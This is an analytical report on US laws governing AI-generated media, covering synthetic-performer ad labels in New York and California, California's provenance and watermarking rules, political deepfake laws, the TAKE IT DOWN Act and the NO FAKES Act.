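The civil penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for any subsequent one. Suppose a clothing company knowingly runs 40 different ads with generated models and labels none of them. The total depends on what counts as a violation:

| Reading | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The campaign is one violation | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Each ad is a violation, and a violation is "subsequent" only after a penalty for an earlier one | 40 × $1,000 | $40,000 |
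| Each ad is a violation, and all but the first are "subsequent" | $1,000 + 39 × $5,000 | $196,000 |
| Each placement is a violation, and each ad runs on 10 websites | $1,000 + 399 × $5,000 | $1,996,000 |

The statute does not settle how to count violations, but its wording favours counting by ad, because the duty is to disclose "in such advertisement" and each unlabelled ad breaches that duty separately. The case for counting by placement is weaker, since the duty falls on whoever produces or creates the ad, and putting it on another website does not produce it again. But the statute does not explain when two versions are different ads, so the company would argue that 40 crops of one photograph are a single ad.

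No official guidance filled this gap in the law's first months. At the end of August 2026, Croke Fairchild knew of no guidance from the attorney general and concluded that companies could not confidently predict their exposure in a large campaign. Even the $196,000 would be easy for a national brand to pay, but hard for a small online shop that generates hundreds of product pictures.

### Enforcement and practice since June 2026

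Section 396-b does not specify who enforces it and does not expressly allow private lawsuits. Lawyers expect the attorney general to enforce it under her general powers. Net Influencer reports that her office had begun to receive complaints from the public by early September. Complaints are a poor way to find the most convincing synthetic performers, because viewers who mistake them for real people have no reason to complain.

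Some businesses have changed their practices. RollWorks, an advertising platform, tells its customers that ads with AI-generated people need a disclaimer to run in New York. Section 396-b does not require platforms to give this instruction, but it may do more than occasional fines to get ads labeled, since a platform can repeat it to every customer. *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that David Donovan, president of the New York State Broadcasters Association, said on the day the law took effect that local stations were ready to comply.

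Hawaii followed New York when House Bill 2137 became law on July 14, 2026, according to the Governor of Hawaii's *Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Kelley Drye's *Hawaii Enacts a “Synthetic Performer” Law* calls the bill's rule "virtually identical" to New York's.

### California's SB 1050

Governor Newsom signed California's similar bill, Senator Angelique Ashby's SB 1050, on September 16, 2026, at the headquarters of SAG-AFTRA, the union for screen actors and broadcasters, which sponsored the bill (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs new law to protect workers* (2026)). The final text sets no starting date (GovBuddy's *SB 1050* (2026)), so the law should take effect on January 1, 2027, under the state's usual rule.

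| Point | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Generative AI or any software algorithm | Generative AI only |
| Figures | Any synthetic performer | Those that appear or speak "prominently" |
| Audio ads | Exempt | Included |
| Advertiser's knowledge | Actual knowledge | No express requirement |
| Wording of the label | Advertiser's choice | Close to one of two model sentences |
| Media that carry the ad | Exempt | Must withdraw an ad after receiving a court order against it |
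| Civil penalty | $1,000, then $5,000 | Up to $2,500 |

The model sentences are "this performance features a synthetic performer" and "no human performer is depicted". The second would be false in an ad that mixes real and generated people, so a national advertiser would do better to use the first in both states.

A figure is prominent if it demonstrates the product in the foreground, gives the commercial message, or illustrates or reacts to that message. A figure that illustrates or reacts to the message need not be in the foreground, so a blurred crowd might count if it cheers when the narrator names the price, but might not if it only walks past.

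California's law may also not cover some printed ads that New York's does. It applies only if the advertiser publishes the ad in an "advertising medium", which the definition ties to businesses that carry audio or audiovisual ads. An AI-generated model on a paper poster would need a label in New York, but a company that displays only paper posters may not count as an advertising medium in California.

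A violation counts as false advertising. Public prosecutors can then seek penalties of up to $2,500 per violation under the Unfair Competition Law, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the June version, *SB 1050 (Ashby)* (2026). If each of the 40 clothing ads were one violation, the maximum would be $100,000. False advertising is also a misdemeanor in California, so a knowing violator could in principle face a criminal charge.

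The committee notes that private plaintiffs must have lost money and can seek only repayment and a court order. It expects public prosecutors to bring nearly all the cases. A shopper who bought a dress because of a generated model might show such a loss if the dress hung quite differently on a real body, but a viewer's annoyance would not be enough. Private enforcement is therefore more limited than some accounts suggest. *New York Started It. California Looks To Be Next* (Jablon and Malouf, 2026), for example, suggests that the law may give private litigants a broader and more familiar route than New York's.

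### The union and the advertising industry

In support of the labels, SAG-AFTRA told California's legislators that people "deserve to know who is selling to them" and that disclosure gives advertisers and consumers a clear choice about replacing human performers. Rebecca Damon, who directs its New York local, said that New York's law would "mitigate" such replacement. The official justification for the New York bill, which the law firm MSK quotes, focuses instead on how synthetic performers and manipulated media "contribute to a false news narrative". That reason fits the law poorly, since the law covers commercial ads and not news.

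Advertising trade bodies opposed the laws in both states. In *NY Legislature Passes the Nation’s First Synthetic Performer Disclosure Bill*, the American Association of Advertising Agencies (4As) complained of "compliance uncertainty" in New York. Part of its criticism no longer applies because it concerned an earlier bill that also covered generated voices. The complaint about uncertainty still applies because the law defines neither the label nor a violation. The New York State Broadcasters Association welcomed the exemptions that legislators added but still worried about the breadth of the definition.

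In California, the 4As, the Association of National Advertisers and the American Advertising Federation opposed SB 1050 outright. The California Broadcasters Association, the Motion Picture Association and the technology group TechNet opposed it unless legislators amended it. They won several changes. The final law drops a rigid 55-character label, applies only to prominent figures and exempts AI features that make ads accessible to disabled people. It lacks two provisions the coalition had requested, a 30-day period for correcting mistakes and a $25,000 cap on penalties.

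The coalition's main request was to require a label only where the synthetic performer was likely to deceive a reasonable consumer about an important aspect of the product. TechNet (2026) argued in August that the bill would put warnings on ads that "deceive no one" and so weaken the warnings that matter. Robert Freund, an advertising lawyer quoted in Net Influencer, also doubts that a synthetic performer does harm merely by seeming real.

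This objection is persuasive for a generated jogger in the distance behind a car, but not where the performer's body is evidence about the product. A picture of a dress on a generated model shows software's prediction of how the dress would fit, not how it fits a real person. Ordinary false-advertising law might deal with the worst pictures, but someone would have to prove deception in each case. A fixed rule is easier to apply and easier for a small advertiser to understand, though it requires some labels that are of no use to viewers. California's prominence test is a reasonable compromise, although its third category is too loose. The two sides also disagree about whether a state may constitutionally force businesses to make such disclosures.

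The text of the laws gives weaker support to the claim that they protect jobs. SB 1050 expressly permits anyone to create and distribute synthetic content, although Ashby described it as "disallowing AI to replace real people". An advertiser that adds the label can replace its whole cast with synthetic performers. In New York, it can also replace a radio announcer without a label, or use one consenting star's digital replica in place of ten lesser-known actors.

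SAG-AFTRA's contracts go further for the productions they cover. According to the committee, the union's 2026 agreement with film and television studios bars synthetic performers unless they add significant value, and requires producers to notify the union and bargain before using them. Croke Fairchild says the union's separate contract for commercials is also stricter than section 396-b in some respects. The label rule applies more widely, because it also covers advertisers that haven't signed a union contract.

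### How viewers respond to labels

Whether disclosure protects jobs or consumers depends on how people respond to it. In the arguments the committee reprints, SAG-AFTRA cites no experiment on this. The coalition warns that people will stop noticing labels if there are too many ("label fatigue"), but supports this only with a general reference to the courts.

The most direct test would randomly assign viewers to see an ad with the label, the same ad without it, or a version with a human actor. Researchers would need to measure whether viewers noticed the label, whether they trusted the ad and the company less, and whether they still bought the product. A drop in trust would be ambiguous on its own, because viewers might have corrected a false impression of how a dress fits or begun to doubt an accurate claim about its price.

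The union's two aims also require somewhat different results. If a label made viewers much less willing to buy, advertisers would have a reason to hire human performers. They would also have more reason to hide the label or to use New York's knowledge rule by avoiding learning how an agency made the picture. If viewers noticed the label and bought just as readily, they would be better informed, but the law would do little for performers' jobs.

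Experiments would also need to examine ads without labels, because people used to seeing "synthetic performer" may conclude that anyone not labeled is real. In New York that would often be wrong, because section 396-b does not require a label for a consenting celebrity's replica or for a figure that the advertiser does not know is synthetic.

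## Labels and provenance data for other synthetic media

New York's advertising law works only if an advertiser knows that a performer is synthetic and labels the ad. California's AI Transparency Act, in force since August 2026, places the main duty on the company that makes the AI tool, whose software can automatically mark every picture with provenance data. This data helps only if it is still there when somebody sees the picture. Websites that distribute the pictures and companies that make cameras will have duties later.

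### Signed metadata and watermarks

Signed metadata is a record stored in the same file as the picture. The best-known format is Content Credentials, published by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. An image generator that uses this format does three things:

1. It writes a record of which system made the picture and when.
2. It calculates a hash, a short code that would change if anybody altered the picture.
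3. It signs the record and the hash with a secret key that only the company holds.

Anyone can then check the signature with a matching public key. If somebody changes the date in the record, the signature no longer matches the record, and if somebody repaints part of the picture, the hash no longer matches the picture. But deleting the whole record takes no skill, and many websites do it automatically when they shrink an uploaded file. A picture without a record could therefore be a real photograph or an AI image that has lost its record.

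A valid signature also proves only who signed the record. If somebody used a signing camera to photograph an AI-generated image of a flood on a screen, the photograph would carry a valid signature, correctly showing that the camera took it.

A watermark is a faint pattern in the pixels themselves, so a screenshot copies it along with the picture. The detector has to tolerate some damage without mistaking ordinary photographs for AI images. Suppose a watermark hides a message of 48 bits (ones and zeros), and the detector reports a match if at least 41 are correct. In an unmarked photograph, each bit has a 50% chance of being correct by luck, so the chance of a false alarm is:

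[C(48,41) + C(48,42) + … + C(48,48)] / 2^48 ≈ 3.1 × 10^-7

Here C(48,41) is the number of ways to choose which 41 bits are correct. This gives about one false alarm in 3.2 million photographs, and a marked picture can lose seven of its 48 bits and still be recognised. At that rate, a platform that checked 100 million real photographs a day would flag about 31 by mistake. Accepting fewer correct bits would catch more damaged pictures but also flag more real ones.

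### What California requires of AI companies

The California Legislature passed the act in 2024 as SB 942. AB 853, reproduced in the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act*, postponed the act's start from January 1 to August 2, 2026, and added duties for platforms and camera makers. Less than two months after the act began, SB 1000 rewrote it with immediate effect. Many guides to the act are therefore out of date, including on which companies it covers.

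| Point | August 2 to September 29, 2026 | Since September 30, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Makers of public AI systems with over one million monthly users | Makers of any AI system open to the public in California |
| Visible label | The company must offer it as an option | No duty |
| Hidden mark | Required | Required, with stricter rules on content and durability |
| Free tool for the public | "AI detection tool" | "Disclosure verification tool" |
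| Customer who disables the marks | The company revokes the license | The company ends the license or demands a fix |

The hidden mark, which the act calls a latent disclosure, must give the company's name, the AI system and its version, the time and date, and a unique number for the picture. It can contain these details or link to a permanent web page that does. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), the mark must now also show whether the system created the content or only altered it, and be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove. Cropping, resizing and colour changes count as minor modifications and need no mark.

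Dropping the visible label, called a manifest disclosure, probably does the public little harm, because the old rule let users choose whether to include it and anyone who wanted to deceive people would have left it out.

The free tool must let people upload a file or paste a link to find out whether the company's own system made or altered the content. The company may use another firm's tool if that tool meets the requirements. SB 1000 also bars companies from demanding that the tool's users provide more personal information than compliance strictly requires.

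The marking duties apply only to images, video and audio. LexBlog points out that they leave out text, even though the act's definition of generative AI mentions it, so an AI-written news story needs no mark. SB 1000 also narrowed the entertainment exemption, which used to include television, films and streaming and now covers only video games without user-made content. Until 2029, SB 1000 exempts systems designed mainly as assistive technology, such as a synthetic voice for someone who cannot speak.

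AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025) gives the civil penalty as $5,000 per violation. Under the 2024 text, each day of noncompliance by an AI company is a separate violation, so a company that left out the marks for 30 days would owe $150,000. A large company could easily afford that, but since September the act has also covered a student who puts a home-made image generator online, for whom it would be a serious sum. Falsely claiming the assistive exemption carries a penalty of $50,000.

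#### Customers who remove the marks

A business that licenses an AI company's model might modify it to produce unmarked pictures. Once the AI company knows that an identifiable customer has done this, it has 72 hours to end the license or notify the customer. A customer that receives notice has 96 hours to restore the marks or stop using the system. Under these deadlines, the customer could produce millions of unmarked pictures in the week after the AI company learns of the change. If the customer doesn't report that it has complied, the AI company must tell the attorney general.

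The AI company has no duty to look for customers who remove the marking code. This matters most for models that anyone can download, because the developer may never learn who removed it. Starting January 1, 2027, AB 853 partly addresses this by barring websites that host AI systems from knowingly offering ones that do not comply, but a person who already has a copy can keep using it.

### One image from generator to feed

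Suppose a man in Fresno uses an image generator on February 1, 2027, to make a picture of a flooded hospital and posts it on a large social network as news. The company behind the generator must embed the hidden mark when the picture is made. He then crops the picture on his phone. The act does not require him to preserve the mark or tell anyone the picture is fake. If he used another company's AI to add a rescue boat, that company would have to add its own mark.

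The social network's duties begin when he uploads the picture. From January 1, 2027, a platform with more than two million monthly users must check whether content carries provenance data in a widely adopted standard format. It must tell viewers when the data reliably shows that AI made the picture, and let them inspect the data. It may not knowingly remove the data if keeping it is technically feasible. These rules also cover search engines, file-sharing sites and mass messaging services.

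A viewer in Sacramento could then open the details and learn which system made the flood picture and when. The platform does not have to delete the picture, show it to fewer people or write "fake" across it. *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), from the office of Senator Josh Becker, who sponsored the original act, describes the aim as giving people better information instead of telling them what to believe.

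If the viewer takes a screenshot and a friend posts it on another network, the signed metadata is lost. A watermark may remain in the pixels, but the second network is only required to look for data in a recognised standard format, and many watermarks can be read only by the company that made them. The friend's followers may therefore see no notice, even if the picture still contains proof of its origin.

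One of them could upload the screenshot to the generator's free tool, which might find the watermark. But each company's tool only has to recognise that company's own output, and the screenshot does not show which company's tool to try. A shared tool that checked for every major company's marks would be much more useful. The act permits companies to use a shared tool but does not require them to build one.

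A real photograph of the hospital could help disprove the fake. Makers of cameras and phones must set devices first produced for sale in California from January 1, 2028 to embed provenance data by default. Most people will own older devices for years afterward, so missing provenance data is not a reason to suspect a photograph.

### How often the marks survive

Platforms mostly failed to identify AI-generated media before they had any duty to show the marks. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (October 2025) tested a video made with OpenAI's Sora that contained Content Credentials. Only YouTube gave viewers any indication that the video was artificial, through a notice in its description. In an audit that month, the publication Indicator posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on major platforms, which labelled only about 30% of them correctly.

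These tests measured whether viewers saw a notice, a stricter standard than whether the mark survived, because a platform could read the metadata and ignore it. California's inspection duty directly addresses that failure. Repeating the same two tests in 2027 would be a good way to check whether platforms comply.

Watermarks survive ordinary handling much better. *The Stable Signature* (Fernandez et al., 2023) reports identifying more than 90% of generated images after they were cropped to a tenth of their content, with a false-alarm rate below one in a million. In *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (Zhao et al., 2024), simpler attacks removed at most 3% of the marks from one robust watermarking system.

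The same researchers then added noise to the marked images and had an AI model reconstruct them, which removed 93% to 99% of the marks. The reconstructed picture looks almost the same to a person, but the model has redrawn the fine detail that contained the pattern. *UnMarker* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2025) describes an attack that works without access to the watermark's detector. After the attack, the most resistant schemes tested had detection rates of at most 43%.

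| What happens to the picture | Signed metadata | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| A platform shrinks or recompresses it | Lost unless the platform preserves it | Usually survives |
| Somebody takes a screenshot | Lost | Usually survives |
| Somebody crops it | Lost or invalid unless the editing program signs a new record | Often survives |
| Somebody has AI redraw it to remove the mark | Lost | Often lost |

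These results come from research watermarks, and commercial ones may do better or worse. Watermarks can help people recognize the many AI pictures that nobody is trying to disguise, including ones that begin as jokes and later circulate as news. They give little protection against a determined fraudster, who can redraw the image or use a generator that doesn't add watermarks.

A company can combine the two methods by hiding a short identifying number in the watermark and keeping the full record online. If a platform deletes the metadata, a tool can read the number and retrieve the record. The combination suits SB 1000 because the act allows a link in place of the full details, and because signed metadata alone falls far short of being extraordinarily difficult to remove. The legislature acknowledged in the bill that "AI provenance technology is still developing", as TechInformed's *California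 AI Transparency Act becomes operative* notes.

### New York's provenance bill

New York did not enact its provenance rule through the 2026 budget. Governor Hochul's January proposal would have required AI companies to tag their output and large platforms to preserve the tags, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Pushes Tags on AI Content, No Political Deepfakes in NY* (2026). An amended budget bill from the New York State Senate (2026) still listed the measure as Part X, but the next version marked Part X "intentionally omitted".

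The legislature passed the idea separately as the Stop Deepfakes Act. MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* says that Hochul has until the end of 2026 to sign or veto the bills from that session. The act would take effect 180 days after becoming law, so if she signed it on December 31, it would take effect on June 29, 2027.

The New York State Senate's *Stop Deepfakes Act* (2025) would require AI companies to attach provenance data to the audio and visual content their systems make or materially modify. The data would name the company, give the time and, where feasible, show which parts are synthetic. That last detail would be useful for a real photograph with one invented person in it. The bill exempts standard editing help and keeps personal information out of the data unless the user chooses to include it.

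| Point | California's act | New York's bill |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Any open to the public in California | Only those created or modified after the law takes effect |
| Free tool for checking content | Required | Not required |
| Platforms | Must tell users about the data and let them inspect it | Must display the data clearly and conspicuously |
| Platform size | Over two million monthly users | No minimum in the definition |
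| Cameras | Covered from 2028 | Not covered |
| Government media | No duty | State agencies must add provenance data where practicable |
| Penalty per violation | $5,000 | Up to $25,000 |

New York's platform duty would help ordinary viewers more, because they would see the information without having to look for it. It could also be harder to satisfy. The bill covers "large online platforms" but sets no minimum size, so a hobby forum with 300 members might have to build the same display as Facebook. The bill exempts file-sharing and messaging services designed for closed groups from the display duty.

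The rule for state agencies covers real pictures as well as synthetic ones. If the governor's office published a signed photograph of a storm briefing, a newspaper could check whether a different version circulating online had come from the state. The sponsor calls the bill "light-touch" in Office of Senator Andrew Gounardes' *Sen. Gounardes’ Stop Deepfakes Act Passes State Senate* (2026), arguing that files already routinely contain metadata. That description is fair for the duty on AI companies but less so for the duty on platforms.

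Hochul proposed a similar rule in January, but on November 20 she vetoed a bill that would have made AI systems warn users about inaccurate answers (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). She objected that the bill applied to every generative AI system regardless of context, including to artistic work that nobody takes as fact, and that it might raise constitutional problems.

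The Stop Deepfakes Act also has no exemption for art, so a platform would have to display the data on an obviously fantastical painting of a dragon. The data would give checkable facts about a particular picture, such as which system made it and when, whereas the vetoed bill would have put the same warning, that answers "may be inaccurate", on every answer. If Hochul still has doubts, she could ask the legislature to amend the act, as she did with the RAISE Act.

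### Connecticut, Utah and Washington

Three other states, Connecticut, Utah and Washington, enacted labelling laws for AI content in 2026, according to Pluribus News (2026). Utah's law is called the Digital Content Provenance Standards Act. Washington Governor Bob Ferguson signed House Bill 1170, which he had requested, on March 24. The law requires large AI companies to use watermarks or metadata that make substantially modified content traceable, according to Nickelsburg (2026) in *Washington passes new AI laws to crack down on misinformation, protect minors*.

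Washington based its bill on California's act. The version its House passed in February included a free detection tool, an optional visible label and a hidden mark, according to JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026). California dropped the optional label seven months later. A company that operates in both states can keep offering it, since California permits visible labels, but state laws will not stay uniform for long if one state copies a law that another is still amending.

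Technical standards may do more than the statutes to keep the rules compatible. California's act and New York's bill both accept formats from established standards bodies, so one well-designed mark could meet most of the requirements in both. Becker's office also quotes the leaders of the European Union's working group on marking AI content as saying that their rules align with California's.

### The common form of political deepfake laws

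Provenance laws apply whatever a picture shows. State laws on political deepfakes apply to what a picture or recording shows about a candidate, and usually place the duty on whoever makes or distributes it. Public Citizen, a consumer group, counted 28 states with such laws in 2025. They differ in detail, but most combine these elements:

- The content realistically shows a candidate doing or saying something that never happened.
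- The person responsible knows it is false, or means to deceive voters or harm the candidate.
- Distribution takes place within a set period before an election, often 60 or 90 days.
- A clear disclaimer that the content is manipulated makes it lawful.
- Satire, parody and news reports about the fake are exempt, and broadcasters often have some protection when they carry paid ads.

Suppose a campaign in a state with a 90-day window releases a realistic fake video of an opponent promising to close every rural hospital. If the campaign posts it 60 days before the election without a disclaimer, the opponent can usually ask a court to stop it, and some states also impose fines or criminal penalties. If the campaign posts it 120 days before the election and then takes it down, the law does not apply, even if voters remember the video.

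Many states require the disclaimer to be noticeable. Written disclaimers must be as large as the other text in the ad and stay on screen for the whole video, and audio must include a spoken notice. Michigan's law follows the common form, with a window of 90 days before an election and an exception for labelled content. Texas bans deceptive deepfake videos in the last 30 days before an election, even if they are labelled. Florida requires a disclaimer year-round. Courts have struck down some political deepfake laws on free-speech grounds.

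A time window limits the burden on speech to the period when a false video could do the most damage and the victim has the least time to respond. This suits a fake released the weekend before the vote but works poorly in a long campaign, when people can still be sharing a fake from July in October without knowing it is false.

### Disclosure in the 2026 midterms

By October 11, 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 political videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70% of them did not disclose it, according to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026). The uses of AI ranged from replacing stock footage to creating deepfakes, including one of a Texas Senate candidate delivering an invented monologue.

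Many of those 155 or more videos may have been lawful. An AI-generated picture of an empty factory shows no candidate, so the typical deepfake law would not cover it. Some states have no such law, and laws that apply only for a set period before an election would exclude other videos. The election was on November 3, so a 90-day window opened on August 5 and a 30-day window opened on October 4, only a week before the count of videos ended. Researchers would need to record what each video showed, and where and when it ran, to measure how many campaigns broke the law.

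The 70% figure may also understate how often campaigns did not disclose their use of AI, because a labelled video is much easier to identify as AI-made than an unlabelled one. The unlabelled videos that researchers missed would probably be the most realistic, which are also the most likely to mislead voters.

Provenance data could have helped researchers find them, but California's marking duty began only three months before the election, and platforms did not yet have to show the marks. Even after January 2027, California's platform rules will not cover ads on broadcast television, where viewers have no metadata to inspect and must rely on a disclaimer.

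## Federal law and bills on digital replicas

State laws on digital replicas differ, but a cloned voice can reach every state within minutes. The United States has no federal right of publicity. In July 2024 the U.S. Copyright Office recommended a federal law on digital replicas because it found existing rules narrow and inconsistent, according to the wiki article *No Fakes Act*. Congress has since passed a law that covers only intimate images. In other cases, federal law helps only if an older rule on trademarks or advertising applies.

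If a producer clones a working singer's voice for a song she never recorded and posts the song on a video site, her options under federal law depend largely on how the producer presents it.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a bill by Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, on May 19, 2025. The law makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without their consent. The image can be a real photograph or a computer-made forgery that a reasonable person could not tell from a real one. If the forgery shows an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it, and that the image is not a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor.

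Since May 19, 2026, websites and apps that mainly host users' content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces these requirements and can seek civil penalties, which in 2025 could reach $53,088 per violation. The act does not let the victim sue the platform or the person who posted the image. It also has no procedure for users to contest a removal and no penalty for false requests.

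The act covers only intimate pictures and video, so the singer could use it against a fake sex video with her face in it, but not against a song.

### False endorsement and deceptive advertising

Federal trademark law prohibits commercial uses that are likely to confuse people about whether somebody sponsored or approved a product. A celebrity can sue an advertiser who imitates them under this rule, known as false endorsement. In 1992 a federal appeals court upheld a finding of false endorsement in a case the singer Tom Waits brought over a snack advertisement that imitated his voice.

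The rule fits the cloned song less well. If the producer sold it as the singer's own new single, fans might buy it by mistake, and she would have a plausible claim. If he called it an AI imitation, few listeners would think she had approved it. Courts also give songs and films more freedom than they give advertisements. An unknown singer would struggle to win in either case, because listeners must connect the voice with her. The voice actors in *Lehrman v. Lovo* lost their trademark claim on similar grounds.

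The FTC can act against deceptive business practices, including an ad in which a digital replica of a celebrity falsely recommends a product. It could also pursue a cloning service that lied to customers about having performers' permission. But the FTC protects consumers, so it would have little reason to act against a song that cloned a singer's voice but misled nobody. The singer could complain to the agency but could not sue under the FTC Act.

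| Use of the clone | TAKE IT DOWN Act | False endorsement | FTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| New song openly presented as an AI imitation | No | Weak claim | Unlikely to act |
| New song sold as the singer's own single | No | Plausible if listeners know her voice | Could act |
| Snack advertisement in her voice | No | Strong if she is famous | Could act |
| Fake intimate video | Crime, with removal in 48 hours | Weak claim | Enforces the removal duty |

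Copyright protects the singer's recordings but not the sound of her voice, so it would not cover the openly labelled song either. She would have to rely on state law, and her rights would depend on which state's law applied.

### The right in the NO FAKES Act

The Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe Act (NO FAKES Act) would cover all four uses in the table. The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), in the version the Judiciary Committee reported on June 24, would give every individual, famous or not, a property right to authorize digital replicas of their voice or visual likeness.

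The bill defines a digital replica as a new, computer-generated and highly realistic representation that is readily identifiable as a particular individual. Either the person did not perform in the work, or the "fundamental character" of their performance has been materially altered. The definition excludes human impersonators, so the bill avoids the problem with tribute bands that critics see in Tennessee's ELVIS Act.

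Under the bill, anyone who makes a replica available to the public would be liable if they knew, or deliberately avoided knowing, that the right holder had not agreed. Labelling the replica as AI-generated would be no defence. Making a clone and keeping it private would not violate the rule, and neither, probably, would telephoning a woman in her grandson's voice to defraud her, because a single call is not public. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a leading sponsor, presents the bill as a tool against online scams, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). That description fits fake celebrity ads much better than fraudulent phone calls.

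The main exemptions cover:

- news, public affairs and sports programs in which the replica is relevant to the subject
- documentaries and historical or biographical works, unless the replica creates a false impression that the person took part
- commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody
- fleeting or negligible uses

None of these exemptions applies to sexually explicit replicas.

### Licenses and rights after death

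The singer could license her right during her life but could not sell it outright, and her creditors could not take it in bankruptcy. An adult would have to sign the license herself. It could last at most 10 years and would have to include a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. A minor's license could last at most five years, would end at 18 and would need a court's approval. These limits would not apply to a license governed by a collective bargaining agreement that addresses digital replicas.

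The federal bill's terms are stricter than the state contract laws. In California, New York and Illinois, a vague replica clause is enforceable if a lawyer negotiated it for the performer. The federal bill would require a description of the uses even if a lawyer negotiated the license. A lawyer-negotiated clause that allowed a replica "in any production, in any medium, forever" could therefore be enforceable in California but would not be a valid license under the federal bill.

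The 10-year limit also protects a young performer from a deal that would still bind her decades later. But after the license expired, a company could keep using replicas it had made under the license, as long as it followed the original terms. For example, a studio could keep selling a film that contained her replica but could not put the replica in a new film.

After death, the right would pass to the person's heirs for 10 years. They could then renew it up to 12 times, for five years each, until 70 years after the death. Each renewal would require a filing with the Copyright Office and proof of authorized public use in the preceding two years. Keeping an old album on sale would be enough, much as it is in Tennessee. The right would also cover people who died before the bill became law. The heirs of anyone dead for more than 10 years would have to register no later than 90 days after the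 law took effect and show use in the two years before its enactment.

### Toolmakers and platforms

A company that offers the public a cloning tool would be liable if it knew of the violation and the tool met any of these tests:

- Its primary design is to make unauthorized replicas of specifically identified people.
- It has little other commercial purpose.
- The company markets it for that use.

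A general program that clones any voice a user uploads would usually be safe from liability. A catalogue of 500 named voices is hard to classify under Tennessee's law, but the bill would more easily cover an unauthorized catalogue because it refers to replicas of an "individual or individuals".

Online services that host users' content would have a system of notice and removal. For the cloned song, it would work like this:

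1. The singer or her record label sends the video site a signed notice. It identifies her and the song and states a good-faith belief that no exemption applies.
2. The site removes the song as soon as is "technologically and practically feasible".
3. The site also removes later uploads that match the song's digital fingerprint, a code that identifies that particular recording.
4. The producer may send a counter-notice. He must sign it in front of a notary and explain, under penalty of perjury, why the removal was a mistake.
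5. The site may then restore the song, but only after at least 14 days, and not if the singer has sued.

A site that followed these steps would not be liable for the song, but one that ignored the notice could be, because section 230 does not shield platforms from intellectual property laws and the bill counts as one.

The bill sets no fixed deadline like the 48 hours in the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The fingerprint rule is fairly narrow. A match must be practically certain, so the singer might have to send another notice if someone reposted the song at a higher pitch. The site would have no general duty to search for replicas.

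Music services that receive songs from distributors instead of users would be liable only if they knew a song was unauthorized, and they could avoid liability by removing it promptly after finding out.

### What a violation would cost

The singer could recover her actual losses plus the violator's profits, or a fixed amount if that was higher:

| Violator | Fixed amount for each work |
|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 |
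| A company that is not an online service | $25,000 |
| An online service that made a good-faith effort to comply | $25,000 |
| An online service that made no such effort | $5,000 per display, copy or transmission, up to $750,000 |

An online service that ignored its duties would reach the $750,000 maximum after 150 displays or copies at $5,000 each. If each view counted as a display, a moderately popular video could pass that number in an hour.

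Courts could also order a violator to stop and award punitive damages for willful violations. A winning plaintiff would recover legal fees, but a winning defendant would recover them only if the plaintiff had sued in bad faith. Plaintiffs would have three years to sue from when they discovered the violation or should have discovered it. As in Tennessee and Illinois, record labels could sue over replicas of artists with whom they had exclusive contracts.

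### The effect on state replica laws

The proposed NO FAKES Act would displace state claims over digital replicas in expressive works, such as songs and films. But it would preserve claims under state law that existed on January 2, 2025, and all state statutes on sexually explicit or election-related replicas. Senator Blackburn's office, in *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, summarises this as preempting future state laws.

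Most of the major state laws would survive because they predate the cutoff. Tennessee's act took effect in July 2024, and the Illinois and California replica rules were in force by January 1, 2025. New York revised its rules on dead performers in December 2025, after the cutoff. A studio could argue that only the older New York law survived, which allowed a dead actor's replica to be used with a disclaimer. The federal right would still require consent from the actor's heirs, but only while they kept the right renewed. New York's right lasts 40 years without renewal.

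| Point | NO FAKES Act | Tennessee | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any replica knowingly made public | Advertising, fundraising and knowing publication | Advertising and merchandise; films, programs and recordings if the person is dead | Advertising and trade; films and recordings if the performer is dead |
| Consent | Signed license with described uses, for up to 10 years | Authorization, with no limits on contract terms | Replica clause needs described uses, a lawyer or a union | Same test for clauses as California |
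| Platform duty | Remove on notice and block matching copies | No removal procedure | No removal procedure | Remove on notice if the performer is dead |
| Remedy | At least $5,000 per work, plus court orders | Damages, court orders and a criminal charge | Damages, with a $10,000 minimum if the person is dead | Damages, with a $2,000 minimum if the performer is dead |

The bill would help a living singer most in New York and California, where the statutes on living people focus on commercial uses such as advertising. It would add less in Tennessee, which already bans knowingly publishing a clone, but she would still gain a removal procedure and a fixed minimum award there.

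### Four versions and a blocked vote

The 2026 bill is the fourth version, after a discussion draft in 2023 and bills in 2024 and 2025, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026). Its sponsors introduced it in both chambers on May 20. Senator Blackburn's office lists three main changes: the counter-notice procedure, technical changes for music streaming, and an exemption for libraries, archives and research institutions.

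The Judiciary Committee then made further changes. One protects people who create a replica that resembles a real person by coincidence, if that person is not publicly known or their likeness has no commercial value. Others bar creditors from seizing the right and require a living adult to sign a license personally. The version introduced in May would have let a representative sign.

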